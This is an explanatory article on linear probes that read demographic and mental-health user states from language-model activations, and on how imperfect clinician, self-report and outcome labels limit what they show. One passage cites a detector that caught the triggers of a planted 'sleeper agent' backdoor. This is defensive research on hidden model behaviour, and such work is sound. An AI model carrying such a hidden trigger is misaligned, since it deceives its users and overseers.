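# What linear probes on language-model activations show when the user-state labels are imperfect

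## What is a linear probe, and what could a user-state label be a label of?

A linear probe is a simple classifier trained to predict some property of a text from the numbers a language model computes while processing that text. Training the probe does not change the model. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) introduced the tool to study what the intermediate layers of a neural network contribute. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists probing classifiers among the most common tools for analysing neural networks.

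Early probes predicted properties such as the part of speech of a word or the length of a sentence. Later probes predict the user state, meaning what is true of the person who wrote the text, such as whether they are depressed, distressed or at risk of suicide. Researchers can't look up a user state as they can a part of speech, so they train the probe on a substitute label, such as a clinician's rating or a later hospital admission. The label may be wrong about the person, and because it was made without the language model, it doesn't record how the model represents them. A probe that predicts the label well may therefore have picked up the user's state, the rater's habits, the wording of the text, or the model's own representation of the user.

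### From text to activations

A language model first splits its input into tokens, which are words, punctuation marks or fragments of words. For example, a common tokenizer cuts "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness" (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026, *Understanding Large Language Models*). The model turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers, each with an attention module and a feed-forward network. The attention module brings information from earlier tokens into the current token's vector. For instance, the vector for "bat" may begin with features of both the animal and the sports equipment, then lose the animal features if "baseball" came earlier in the text. The feed-forward network then transforms each token's vector separately. After the last layer, the model converts the current token's vector into probabilities for the next token.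 A chatbot produces its reply by repeating this prediction, one token at a time.

Neither part of a layer overwrites the vector it receives. Each adds its output to what is already there:

vector after layer ℓ = vector after layer ℓ−1 + attention output + feed-forward output

This running sum is the residual stream, which Barez and colleagues describe as a shared channel through which the parts of the model exchange information. Information added at an early layer can persist to the late layers even if no later computation uses it.

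Activations are the vectors of numbers that a language model computes at each layer for each token of text. *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* (Holmov, Huang and colleagues, 2026) examines three open models in which each residual-stream vector contains 4,096 numbers. A thousand-token conversation in a model with 32 layers would yield 32,000 of these vectors, and anyone training a probe has to choose among them. A common choice is the vector for the last token of the conversation at a single layer, since attention can carry information to that token from everything before it.

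### Training a probe and scoring it

For a yes-or-no label, the usual linear probe is a logistic one:

p = sigmoid(w·h + b)

Here h is the activation vector, w is a weight vector of the same length, and b is the bias, a single number. The product w·h multiplies each activation by its weight and adds up the results. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^−z), converts the total z = w·h + b into a number p between 0 and 1, which is the estimated probability that the label is "depressed". Geometrically, w defines a direction in activation space, and the probe measures how far h lies along it. For labels with more than two values, the softmax function replaces the sigmoid, as in the general form given in *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025).

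Training requires a set of conversations, each with a label y that equals 1 or 0. An optimiser adjusts w and b to reduce the cross-entropy loss, averaged over the set:

loss = −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

The loss is larger for confident mistakes. If y is 1, an output p of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.11, and an output of 0.1 gives about 2.30. Each example changes the weights w in proportion to (y − p)h, which moves w towards h when the label is 1 and away from h when it is 0. The person who wrote the text affects this calculation only through h, which the model computed from the text, and y, which somebody or something else supplied, so the user state is not itself a term in the calculation.

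A probe with 4,096 weights can usually fit a few hundred examples perfectly, whatever their labels, so its accuracy on those examples is not evidence that the activations encode the label. The standard procedure, which *Conditional probing* (2021) describes formally, is to fit the probe on one dataset and evaluate it on another. For user states, the two datasets should contain different people, not just different messages, because otherwise the probe can score well by picking up a particular person's style.

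Held-out accuracy is the share of these unseen examples for which the probe's output, typically cut at p = 0.5, matches the label. It is misleading when a condition is rare. If 10 users in 100 carry the label "depressed", a classifier that always outputs "not depressed" is 90% accurate. Many studies therefore report the AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUROC), which is the chance that a randomly drawn example with a positive label receives a higher p than a randomly drawn example with a negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ordering gives 1. Suppose two users with the label "depressed" receive 0.8 and 0.4, and two without it receive 0.6 and 0.1. Of the four pairs that match a user with the label to one without it, three are in the right order, so the AUC is 0.75, while accuracy at a cutoff of 0.5 is only 50%.

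Accuracy and AUC both measure agreement with the label, which is fine when the labels are reliable. Barez and colleagues describe a 2024 test in which a linear detector identified, with an AUC above 0.99, the prompts that triggered hidden harmful behaviour in a "sleeper agent", a model that acts normally until a trigger appears. Researchers had planted the behaviour, so there was little doubt about which prompts belonged in which class, but labels for mental states are less certain.

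### Where user-state labels come from

Labels for a user state have four main sources, and each stands in a different relation to the person.

Some user-state labels are traits that researchers assign in a role-play prompt before a language model writes the user's side of the conversation. In 2024, Chen and colleagues trained the best-known probes of this kind on the chatbot Llama-2-Chat-13B to predict the age, gender, education and socioeconomic status of role-played users. The label matches the instruction exactly, but there is no person behind it, so strictly speaking there is no user state. The trait also tends to show in what the simulated user writes, which is why a re-analysis, *How High Is 0.6?* (2026), concludes that the published accuracies neither establish nor rule out a user model.

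Self-report, the second source, ranges from a completed questionnaire to a sentence in a public post. *Methodologies for Monitoring Mental Health on Twitter*, a systematic review, lists a score above 30 on the CES-D (a standard depression questionnaire) and a search for the phrase "I have been diagnosed with depression". Of the 29 uses of self-disclosure it counts, 13 involved no quality control, so a quotation or a joke could pass as a diagnosis. Self-disclosure also relies on people's willingness to share such things in public, as *Machine Learning for Multimodal Mental Health Detection* points out. People who are ill but don't disclose it can therefore end up in the supposedly healthy comparison group.

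The third source is a clinician label, a judgement that a trained rater makes from an interview, a record or a text. *Methods in predictive techniques for mental health status on social media* counts 27 uses of human assessment, but the assessors range from practising clinicians to computer scientists and crowd workers, and the review cites a single study as its example of a clinical interview. The rater's evidence matters because a clinician who interviews the user learns things that never reach the model, while one who reads only the transcript has the same evidence as the model and can be misled by the same sentences.

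The fourth is an outcome-based label, which comes from a later event such as a recorded diagnosis, a hospital admission or a suicide attempt. The Twitter review found four cases in which researchers started from news reports of a death by suicide, or from data a family donated afterwards. Such an event is often better documented than a mood, but it is not the person's state while writing. A hospital admission may come months after the writing, and many people at risk will never have an event on record.

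Labels rarely come from clinical sources. Of the 136 studies in the scoping review *Mental Health Risk Detection From Social Media Text Data*, 104 (76.5%) took their labels from platform proxies (membership of a topic community, keywords, hashtags or users' self-descriptions). Seven used questionnaires or other self-report measures, and six used clinical or administrative records. The proxies are closest to self-report, although nobody asked the users anything. The review covers machine learning on social media in general, not probes specifically, but a probe trained on the same data would use the same labels.

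### State, label and belief

A probe might track any of three things: the user state, the label, or the model's belief about the user. The label reflects the habits and blind spots that went into making it. The model's belief is what the language model takes to be true of the user, whether or not it is true. "Belief" here implies nothing about consciousness. Holmov and colleagues note that such a belief has no external ground truth, because it concerns who the model takes the user to be rather than who the user is. Even a false belief can affect the model's behavior. In their experiments, changing the model's inferred view of the user's intent changed whether it refused the same harmful request.

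The related term *user model* means the information about the user that a language model holds in its activations and that its replies depend on. In *What Kind of User Are You?*, a follow-up to the 2024 work on Llama-2-Chat-13B, Chen, Wu and colleagues report evidence of user models in several open-weight chatbots, in the form of linear directions in the residual stream.

A person's state influences what they write, the model computes its activations from that writing, and the clinician may read the same writing or may know more. A probe can therefore track the person's state only to the extent that it affects what they write. If two people send identical messages under the same instructions, a fixed model computes the same activations for both, and no probe can tell them apart, even if only one of them is depressed.

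For example, a depressed woman might write cheerfully to a chatbot, joking about her week, using plenty of exclamation marks and asking for a recipe with as few steps as possible. A clinician reads the transcript and rates her "not depressed". But the chatbot treats her as low, replying gently, praising her for cooking at all and asking whether she has somebody to talk to. This may be because she mentioned cancelling a dinner. If "low" and "depressed" count as the same thing, the user state is "depressed", the label is "not depressed" and the model's belief is "depressed". A probe's output for her depends on what it has learned to track.

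| What the probe tracks | Output for this user | Counts as | Right about | Wrong about |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user state | depressed | error | state and model's belief | label |
| The clinician's rating habits | not depressed | success | label | state and model's belief |
| Cheerful wording | not depressed | success | label | state and model's belief |
| The model's belief about the user | depressed | error | model's belief and state | label |

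The probe output scored as correct for the woman is wrong about both her state and the model's belief. Suppose a test set has 100 users. For 90 of them, the state, label and belief agree. For the other 10, as for the woman, the label matches neither the state nor the belief. A probe that gave every user's true state would be 90% accurate, and one that reproduced the clinician's labels would be 100% accurate, so anyone choosing between them by held-out accuracy would pick the second.

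Her case alone does not distinguish a probe that tracks the user state from one that tracks the model's belief, since both output "depressed". Distinguishing them requires a user the model is wrong about, such as a contented man who wants help with a bleak monologue for a play and whom the chatbot's replies treat as low. A probe of the model's belief should output "depressed" for him, while a probe of the user state should not. Similarly, if the clinician tends to rate anyone who mentions poor sleep as depressed, a cheery message about a bad night will show whether a probe has learned the wording or the clinician's rating habits. Users who are depressed, write about despair, are rated "depressed" and get replies suited to a depressed person don't help, because every probe in the table gives the same output for them. If a dataset consists mostly of such users, a probe's high accuracy on it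 will not show which of these things the probe tracks.

### A provisional definition of the model's own representation

Saying that a probe has found the model's own representation of the user is a stronger claim than saying that it predicts a label. As a working definition, a representation of the user is information that is in the activations, can be mistaken, and affects the model's behaviour. These three conditions follow Harding (2023), *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, who draws them from the philosophy of cognitive science and treats them as building blocks of a theory, not as a strict test. They are open to dispute, and *Representation in large language models* (2025) drops the condition that a representation can be mistaken.

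Held-out accuracy bears directly only on the first condition, and even there it is weak evidence that the model has learned anything about the property. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt, 2026) shows that a linear probe can also be accurate on random features if the set of features is rich enough. In the paper's simulation, a linear map recovered two hidden variables almost perfectly from an untrained network about 100 units wide. The tests on trained networks used image models, so the extent of the problem in chatbots is uncertain, but the mathematical argument does not depend on the kind of input.

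The model's belief has a content of its own because it can be wrong. In Harding's toy example, a model judges "John danced waltzes across the room" to be ungrammatical, and a researcher might explain this by saying that the model has taken "waltzes" for a verb. The explanation only makes sense if the model can be wrong about the word. The same is true of user states. If the activations for the contented playwright's conversation resemble those for depressed users, and the replies turn solicitous, then the model is mistaken about him. A probe that correctly detected the model's belief would be marked wrong by a label that correctly describes the playwright.

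A probe alone does not test whether the model's behaviour depends on the information the probe reads. Barez and colleagues point out that activations can contain information left over from earlier processing that no later layer uses. With the cheerful woman, a probe might read "depressed" from such leftover information while the gentle tone of the replies came from something else, such as a general tendency to be encouraging whenever a user asks for an easy recipe. To rule this out, researchers have to alter the information in the activations and observe whether the replies change.

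## What have probes of chatbots' user models found?

Most published probes of chatbots' user models predict demographic attributes such as age, gender and social class, not mental states. These attributes are a useful test case because people can usually report their own age or gender, which makes a chatbot's mistakes about them easier to notice. The studies concern implicit personalization, the term Jin, Heil and colleagues (2024) use in *Implicit Personalization in Language Models* for when a model infers a user's background from cues in the prompt and tailors its response to that inference. Researchers probe for the inference because chatbots' explanations of how they arrived at an answer are unreliable.

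### Role-played users and an appended sentence

This line of work began with the 2024 probes of Llama-2-Chat-13B. Their readings feed TalkTuner, a dashboard that shows people what the chatbot appears to assume about them. TalkTuner's developers trained the probes on 13,900 role-played conversations, using the assigned attributes as labels. As a check, GPT-4 inferred the attributes from the conversations. Its answers matched the labels 88% of the time for age, 93% for gender and 95% for socioeconomic status, but the developers reported no figure for education. These match rates suggest that the attributes were usually visible in the text, at least to another language model.

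The developers added the sentence "I think the {attribute} of this user is" after the conversation, and the main probes, called reading probes, used the activations at the end of that sentence. Their accuracy ranged from 0.94 to 0.98 across the four attributes. A second set, called control probes, used the activations at the end of the user's message, with nothing added, and reached 0.91 to 0.96. These probes are unrelated to control tasks, which use arbitrary labels.

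The added sentence changes what the model has to predict. After "I think the age of this user is", the most likely next token is part of an age, so the layers combine whatever cues the conversation contains into an answer. Without the sentence, they may never do so, because the model can explain how to descale a kettle, for example, without working out the user's age. A reading probe may therefore detect an answer that the model computed only because of the added sentence and did not use in its reply.

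The control probes avoid this problem because, in this kind of model, later text can't change the activations of earlier tokens. Their accuracy was only two or three points lower, so most of the information that predicts the label was present before the sentence. But the model hadn't necessarily inferred an age by then. The vector might contain mentions of homework and bedtime as two separate facts, which a probe trained on thousands of labelled examples can learn to combine to predict age.

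For age, the reading probes also agreed with the labels more often than GPT-4 did (at least 94% against 88%). Llama-2-Chat may simply represent age well. But the probes also had an advantage over GPT-4, because they were trained on examples of how a language model writes when told to play an adolescent. If the probes learned to recognize that style, they learned a habit of the model that produced the labeled examples, much as a probe trained on clinician labels can learn a clinician's habits.

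Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025) make a related criticism in *Reading Between the Prompts*. They point out that TalkTuner's conversations convey the user's attributes mostly through the stereotypes of the model that wrote them, so the effect of stereotypes on the chatbot can't be isolated. The re-analysis *How High Is 0.6?* raises a similar doubt about the conversations' wording.

### Real users

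TalkTuner's developers also tested the dashboard with 19 real users. After six turns of conversation, the probes were right about them 78% of the time, well below the accuracy for role-played users. Over all turns, accuracy was 70.4% for men and 58.6% for women. In a group this small, a few people could account for much of that difference.

The accuracy may have been lower because the probes were trained only on role-played text and misread the activations that real messages produce. Or the probes may have read the activations correctly, but Llama-2-Chat represented the user incorrectly. Measuring accuracy against the users' real attributes doesn't distinguish between these two errors.

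The second explanation fits better for one participant, a man whom the probe classified as "female" and to whom the chatbot showed dresses. The probe's output misstated his gender but matched how the model was treating him, as the output of a probe of the model's belief would in the playwright's case. Something in his messages could have led to both the probe's output and the dresses, so TalkTuner's developers used steering to test separately whether the replies depend on what the probe reads.

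For the 2025 follow-up, *What Kind of User Are You?*, Chen and colleagues again took their labels from role-played users, with ChatGPT and LLaMa playing the parts. They removed non-binary users from the dataset after finding that the generated conversations and the resulting classifiers confused non-binary identity with sexual orientation. Held-out accuracy would not have exposed this problem, because the held-out conversations would have contained the same confusion.

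Chen and colleagues then applied their probes, without further training, to Reddit comments by people who had reported their own gender, and the probes were 89.5% accurate. This is better evidence than another set of role-played conversations, because it shows that the probes had learned more than how ChatGPT plays a woman. It is still weak evidence of a user model, because the comments were not messages to a chatbot. Also, if men and women on Reddit tend to discuss different subjects, a probe could do well by detecting the subject.

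To find out which words a probe responds to, the researchers removed individual words from the user's input and measured how the probe's output changed. If removing "boyfriend" changes the output from "female" to "male", the output depends heavily on that word, and the probe is likely to label a man who mentions his boyfriend as female.

### Users who state their attributes

Researchers can avoid role-play by writing the attribute into the user's message. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Linear socio-demographic representations emerge in Large Language Models from indirect cues*, built 2,500 short dialogues in which users state their gender (male or female), race (Black or White) and class (rich or poor), and used the stated attributes as labels. They also used 500 prompts from collections of factual and programming questions, in which users don't state these attributes.

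Every dialogue with a statement also mentions someone whose attributes differ from the user's. One user writes, "I'm a woman, I'm White, I'm poor, my neighbor is rich." A probe that only detected the word "rich" would get this user's class wrong. The probes used the vector for the last token of the prompt, so they did not need an added sentence like TalkTuner's. At the best layer, the AUC was 0.999 for Qwen3 14B, 0.995 for Magistral 24B, 0.990 for GPT-OSS 20B and 0.921 for OLMo2-1B, a much smaller model.

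Scores this high are unsurprising when the text states the attribute. In a more informative test, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti ran the same probes on prompts in which users mention only their name, and compared the outputs with US census records. For Magistral, the probes distinguished typically male first names from typically female ones with an AUC of 0.989, and last names common among Black Americans from those common among White Americans with an AUC of 0.984.

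They did the same for 50 occupations. In the three larger models, the gender probe's output rose with the share of women in the occupation, with rank correlations between 0.785 and 0.866 (1 would mean an identical ordering and 0 no relation). The class probe's output tracked hourly wages less closely, with correlations of 0.701 for GPT-OSS, 0.430 for Magistral and 0.396 for Qwen.

A third comparison used a survey in which 398 Americans placed 59 items, such as sports and vehicles, on scales of gender, race and class. The probes on GPT-OSS ordered 80.3% of the item pairs as the respondents did for gender and race, and 68.3% for class. Guessing would give 50%, and the probes reached only 51.2% for the class associations of clothes.

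The reference data in these three comparisons describe populations and popular opinion, not individual users. If a man says he is a nurse and the probe's output is "female", the output matches the labour statistics but is wrong about him. Agreement with the statistics is therefore evidence about the associations a model has learned, which is closer to evidence about its beliefs than about its users. The training data support this interpretation. In OLMo2's public training text, the share of women among the people described in each occupation correlated at 0.795 with the gender probe's output.

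However, a probe may detect an association with a word rather than a belief about the user. Older word embeddings, which assign each word one fixed vector, linked occupations with gender even though they had no user to represent. The vector for a message about nursing may contain a similar association whoever the nurse is. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's occupation prompts mention the user's own job, so they don't show whether a message about a neighbour who is a nurse would change the output as much.

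### When the topics contradict the statement

Neplenbroek and colleagues varied what users say about themselves separately from what they talk about. They built 14,000 conversations from templates and ran them with Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B. The user either states an attribute at the start ("Hello, I'm a 16-year-old") or gives no personal information, then makes six rounds of requests about food, drinks, hobbies or character traits. The items are either neutral, such as bread, or stereotypically associated with a group, as miso soup is with Asian users and beer is with men.

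Each training label was the group that the user stated in the opening message, or "no information" if the user stated none. The researchers trained the probes only on these openings, using 442 to 1,282 per attribute and adding TalkTuner's sentence after each. Accuracy reached 100% within the first half of the layers. They then applied the probes to the longer conversations, again adding the sentence.

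They also measured the models' outputs. Surprisal is the negative logarithm of the probability a model gives a word, so the group with the lowest surprisal after the added sentence is the model's most likely completion of that sentence. Direct questions such as "What is my race?" revealed little, because the models almost never named the stereotyped group. Indirect questions, such as a request for a story about a festival from the user's culture, revealed more. The researchers counted how many answers mentioned one particular group and no other.

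These measures often disagree after six rounds, as a selection of the results shows.

| Model and conversation | Group counted | Probe output | Lowest surprisal | Indirect answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma; race unstated, Asian stereotypes | Asian | 98.8% | 98.4% | 0.2% |
| Llama; race unstated, Asian stereotypes | Asian | 24.6% | 0.8% | 25.8% |
| Llama; age unstated, neutral topics | child | 90.4% | 10.4% | 1.6% |
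| OLMo; gender stated, neutral topics | stated gender | 44.1% | 90.4% | 43.8% |
| Gemma; user states male, female stereotypes | female | 41.4% | 50.4% | 8.6% |
| Gemma; user states Black, Hispanic stereotypes | Hispanic | 74.2% | 59.2% | 1.8% |

The OLMo result shows that a probe can miss information that the model still has. By the end of the conversation, the probe predicted the user's stated gender less than half the time, but that gender was still the model's most likely completion in 90.4% of conversations. The probe probably failed because it was trained on one-line openings and doesn't transfer well to the activations of a longer conversation.

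The same problem may explain why the probe on Llama output "child" for 90.4% of users who had said nothing about their age and asked only about neutral topics. Stereotypically childish topics raised the figure by only 4.4 percentage points, to 94.8%, so the 94.8% alone would overstate Llama's sensitivity to such topics. A probe for depression would need the same comparison with users who mention nothing relevant to their mood.

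The last two rows concern users whose topics contradict what they said about themselves. If the probe outputs "Hispanic" for a user who says he is Black, the output doesn't match the label, but it could still match Gemma's belief. Gemma's answers give little support for this, since only 1.8% mentioned Hispanic people alone, while 46.2% mentioned Black people alone. The evidence is stronger for men who talked about stereotypically female topics. Gemma mentioned only women in 8.6% of its answers to them, compared with 0.6% when the topics were neutral, so its answers shifted in the same direction as the probe's outputs, but much less.

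The counts of answers are imperfect because they detect only explicit mentions of a group. They miss a story about Lunar New Year that never uses the word "Asian", and they miss Llama's habit of replying in Spanish to users who say they are Hispanic. This may help explain why Gemma's answers hardly ever named Asian people, even though its probe and surprisal results both indicated an Asian user in more than 98% of conversations. But it can't explain every disagreement in the table. For Llama and the same Asian stereotypes, the probe matched the answers closely and surprisal did not. For Llama and age, surprisal was much closer to the answers than the probe was.

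### Comparing activations with replies, without a probe

Yan, Wu and Le (2026), in *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, measured the link between activations and replies without training a probe. For each of nine demographic groups, they used GPT-4o to write 50 pairs of conversations. Both conversations in a pair cover the same topics and end with the same request for five film recommendations. In one, the user drops hints associated with the group, such as a mention of Kwanzaa, while the other has neutral remarks in their place.

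The researchers took the activation vectors at the end of the request and subtracted one from the other:

ΔA = A(conversation with hints) − A(neutral conversation)

They then divided the length of ΔA by the length of the activation vector for the request alone, to measure how much the hints changed the activations. They averaged this ratio over the layers with the most influence on the model's next token, and checked whether pairs with a larger average also had a larger change in the recommended films.

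This method doesn't need labels for people, but it does need labels for hints and films. The researchers' list of cues links each hint to a group, and GPT-4o tags each recommended film with the group it is associated with. One of the researchers tagged 90 of the items without seeing GPT-4o's tags, and agreed with 93% of them for race, 83% for gender and 63% for age.

Across five models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, the activation measure often correlated with the change in recommendations. Its correlation with the change in the share of matching films was between 0.72 and 0.85 for hints associated with Black users, and between 0.48 and 0.80 for hints associated with children. The highest correlation, 0.87, was with how much the films' plot summaries changed, for hints associated with Asian users in Llama-3-8B. Hints associated with White users did not significantly change any model's recommendations,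 and the correlations for them were weak.

The results also varied with the request. In Llama-3-8B, the correlation for hints associated with women was 0.66 for films, but 0.17 for books and −0.10 for articles. Information in the activations can therefore correlate with changes in one kind of reply but not another. When a conversation contained hints about two attributes, such as race and gender, ΔA was roughly a weighted sum of the differences each set of hints produced alone. But the recommendations changed 28% to 38% less than the sum of the separate changes, so the size of a signal in the activations does not reliably predict the size of its effect.

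Unlike a probe's accuracy, these correlations connect the activations to what the model does. But the length of ΔA measures how much the activations changed, not what the model inferred about the user. Yan and colleagues do not claim that the models infer a demographic identity, and their design can't separate such an inference from the effect of the hints' topic. A model may recommend films about Black families to a user who mentions Kwanzaa because it infers that the user is Black, or because the user mentioned Kwanzaa. Studies of mental states face the same problem, since a chatbot may give advice about sleep to a user who mentions insomnia whether or not it infers that the user is depressed.

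## How accurate are clinician and outcome labels of mental states?

Researchers can't check a label for depression or suicide risk by asking the user, as they can for age, because the user's answer is only another label. A second clinician's opinion is also only another label. Researchers instead judge these labels by their reliability (whether two raters give the same person the same label) and their validity (whether the label is true of the person).

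Researchers can measure reliability with a second rating, but to measure validity they need independent knowledge of the person's state, which they lack. High reliability doesn't establish validity. If two clinicians read the cheerful woman's transcript and both rate her "not depressed", they agree but are both wrong. Low reliability does limit validity, because two clinicians who disagree about a patient can't both be right.

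### Agreement beyond chance

Like accuracy, raw agreement is misleading when a condition is rare. Two raters who each picked 10% of users at random and labelled them "depressed" would agree about 82% of the users (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9), nearly always because neither had picked them. Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of people to whom both raters give the same label, and p_e is the share expected if each rater assigned labels at random but kept their own overall rate for each label. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

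Shing, Nair and colleagues (2018) asked four experts to rate the suicide risk of 245 users of SuicideWatch, a Reddit forum for people struggling with suicidal thoughts (*Expert, Crowdsourced, and Machine Assessment of Suicide Risk via Online Postings*). Two experts worked from long instructions that listed risk factors, and two from short instructions. The researchers then merged each pair's ratings into a consensus. In the worked example below, each pair counts as one rater, and the four risk levels are reduced to "severe" and "not severe".

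| | Short instructions: severe | Short instructions: not severe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long instructions: severe | 61 | 17 | 78 |
| Long instructions: not severe | 17 | 150 | 167 |
| Total | 78 | 167 | 245 |

The pairs agree on 61 + 150 = 211 users, so p_o is 0.861. Each pair rated 31.8% of users as severe. By chance, both would choose "severe" for 10.1% of users and "not severe" for 46.5%, so p_e is 0.566. Kappa is therefore (0.861 − 0.566) / (1 − 0.566) = 0.68.

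Kappa doesn't show which way the raters differ. In this table the disagreements are evenly split, with 17 in each direction. Counting "moderate" and "severe" together as high risk gives a similar kappa, 0.64, but in 38 of the 39 disagreements only the short-instruction pair rated the user as high risk. Those two experts had a lower threshold for moderate risk, and a classifier trained on their labels could learn the same threshold.

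### Two interviews with the same patient

The American Psychiatric Association tested the reliability of many diagnoses for the fifth edition of its diagnostic manual, the DSM-5. *DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part II* (Regier et al., 2013) reports the results from eleven academic centres. Two clinicians interviewed each patient on separate occasions, using their usual methods and without knowing any previous diagnosis.

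For major depressive disorder in adults, the pooled kappa was 0.28, and values at the four sites ranged from 0.13 to 0.42. For generalised anxiety disorder, kappa was 0.20, though only one site could estimate it precisely. Regier and colleagues class values from 0.20 to 0.39 as "questionable". Agreement was much better for post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), with a kappa of 0.67.

At the Houston site, clinicians diagnosed depression in 36% of patients, with a kappa of 0.25. If one clinician diagnosed a patient with depression, the chance that the other did too was 0.36 + 0.25 × (1 − 0.36), or 52%. For PTSD, which was diagnosed in 42% of patients with a kappa of 0.69, the same calculation gives 82%.

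Agreement can be low even when most diagnoses are correct. Suppose that half the patients are depressed and that each of two clinicians diagnoses 75% of them correctly, making mistakes independently. Both are right for 56.25% of patients and both are wrong for 6.25%, so they agree on 62.5%. Chance agreement is 50%, which makes kappa 0.25, the same as in Houston. If the clinicians instead made their mistakes on the same patients, kappa would rise, but the labels would be no more accurate.

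Some patients may have changed between interviews, so some of the disagreement may not be error. Psychiatric News (2012) quotes David Kupfer, who chaired the DSM-5 task force, as saying that symptoms of depression and anxiety can fluctuate over several weeks. Regier and colleagues add that a second interview often brings out new information.

They also point to comorbidity, meaning that many patients have several disorders at once. One clinician may diagnose a patient with PTSD, depression, anxiety and alcohol use disorder, while another decides that PTSD accounts for all the symptoms. The two agree about PTSD but disagree about the other three diagnoses, even if they heard the same complaints. A label of "not depressed" from the second clinician would reflect a diagnostic habit more than the patient's mood.

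The criteria for depression had not changed since the previous edition, the DSM-IV, and *The Initial Field Trials of DSM-5*, an editorial in the *American Journal of Psychiatry*, describes their poor reliability as carried over from that edition. However, the DSM-IV trials used carefully selected patients and highly trained clinicians, and in some of them two clinicians rated the same videotaped interview. Regier and colleagues therefore expected lower agreement under ordinary conditions. *Standards for DSM-5 Reliability*, a letter written before the results came out, did not accept a lower standard and noted that researchers studying children's skin lesions had called agreement of 0.39 to 0.43 "poor". The reliability of clinician labels can therefore vary a good deal with how the clinicians interview and which patients they see.

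### Raters who see only the text

The experts rated the Reddit users without meeting them, by reading up to five of a user's SuicideWatch posts at a time. They agreed with each other far more than the clinicians in the field trials did, with an average Krippendorff's alpha of 0.812. Alpha is a chance-corrected measure similar to kappa that can handle more than two raters. Crowd workers, who followed the long instructions and rated 865 users, had an alpha of 0.554.

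Each clinician in the field trials conducted their own interview, whereas the Reddit experts all read the same posts, which removes a large source of disagreement. The tasks and measures also differ, so these figures don't show that experts judge suicide risk from posts more accurately than clinicians diagnose depression in person. The experts' agreement shows that they interpreted the posts similarly, but the users they rated "severe" may not have been in the most danger.

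A rater who sees only the text can label only what the text shows. The lowest of the four risk levels means that the rater saw no evidence of risk, so it includes both users who are safe and users who are hiding suicidal thoughts. Raters also had to keep the highest risk level that any post supported, so someone who announced a suicide and later wrote that they had decided against it would still count as severe. This rule probably makes raters more consistent, but the label doesn't describe the user's state at the time of the last post, which is where a researcher might collect activations for a probe.

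Crowd workers matched the experts' consensus for only 123 of the 245 users whom both groups rated. They rated 84 users higher than the experts did and 38 lower, and they chose "severe" for 51 of the 115 users whom the experts placed at moderate risk. Shing and colleagues point out that false alarms may be better than missed cases when the aim is to flag users for review. But when the ratings are used as training labels, hiring more crowd workers would not average out a shared tendency to overrate risk.

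A more recent dataset relies on even fewer raters. In Krishnan, Ahn and Kim (2026), *Beyond the Flag*, one psychiatrist rated 516 SuicideWatch posts on a four-level scale whose levels he had defined. He and two colleagues from his department then independently rated 20 of the posts. Their weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones, ranged from 0.938 to 0.957 across the three pairs. The researchers warn that 20 posts is a small sample and that the other 496 labels depend on one person.

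Krishnan and colleagues describe their label as a proxy for how intensive a response a post warrants. They contrast it with a Korean dataset whose labels grade how harmful the content is, not how much danger the author is in. A post that gives advice on suicide methods could be highly harmful even if its author is at no risk. Probes trained on the two datasets would therefore have different targets, even if both were called suicide detection.

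### Diagnoses and events on record

An outcome-based label depends on whether an event occurred and whether somebody recorded it, not on how a rater interprets the text. In *Facebook language predicts depression in medical records*, Eichstaedt, Smith and colleagues (2018) studied 683 patients of an American emergency department who shared their Facebook posts and medical records, and counted the 114 with a diagnostic code for depression as depressed. A classifier based on words and topics reached an AUC of 0.69 using only posts from before the first such code, or before the same date for the comparison patients.

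The depression code can be wrong in either direction. It may record only that a patient mentioned past depression, with no clinical assessment and no current symptoms. Depressed people may also have no code because they never saw a doctor or because the doctor missed the depression, which is common in primary care. The researchers excluded 40 potential comparison patients who had related diagnoses and 36 who had antidepressant prescriptions but no depression code. These exclusions did not remove depressed people whom nobody had diagnosed or treated.

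Missed diagnoses are unlikely to be spread evenly. Shing and colleagues cite a figure of nearly 124 million Americans living in areas with an official shortage of mental health providers. Depressed people in those areas have fewer chances to be diagnosed, so a label of "not depressed" is more likely to be wrong for them.

People who frequently see doctors have more chances to get a depression code. Eichstaedt and colleagues report that the topic most strongly associated with a later code concerned hospitals, pain and surgery, ahead of tears and crying. They note that depressed people visit emergency departments more often. But the association could also arise because physically ill people see more doctors, one of whom eventually notices the depression. A classifier could then gain accuracy by predicting who will see a doctor.

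The classifier agreed with medical records about as well as standard screening questionnaires did in an earlier study of elderly adults. Eichstaedt and colleagues count this in the classifier's favour. It may also mean that the records are a poor standard to test against, since validated questionnaires don't match them well either.

A diagnosis label can also be wrong for text written long before the diagnosis. Some of the Facebook posts were up to six years old, and a patient may have been well when writing the early ones. In a subset of 307 patients, the AUC was 0.72 for posts from the six months before the first depression code, but 0.62 for a six-month window that ended three months before it. *Identifying signals associated with psychiatric illness utilizing language and images*, which used clinically confirmed diagnoses, also found that some differences between patients and healthy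 volunteers were larger close to the first psychiatric hospital admission. The date of a diagnosis is an uncertain guide to when the illness began, because doctors often record depression late.

The codes for suicide attempts are also imperfect, though an attempt may seem easier to establish than depression. Walsh, Ribeiro and Franklin (2017) started with 5,167 adults whose records contained a code for self-injury. Experts reviewed the records and confirmed a suicide attempt for 3,250 of the adults. For the other 1,917, or 37%, the injury was accidental or not suicidal, or the experts couldn't verify an attempt. A researcher who relied on the code alone would have counted these 1,917 adults as having attempted suicide.

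Help can also prevent an attempt. If a woman tells a chatbot that she plans to kill herself and a friend stops her, her outcome label would be "no attempt", although she was at high risk when she wrote. This error may be especially common for the most explicit messages, because other people can intervene more easily when someone states a plan openly.

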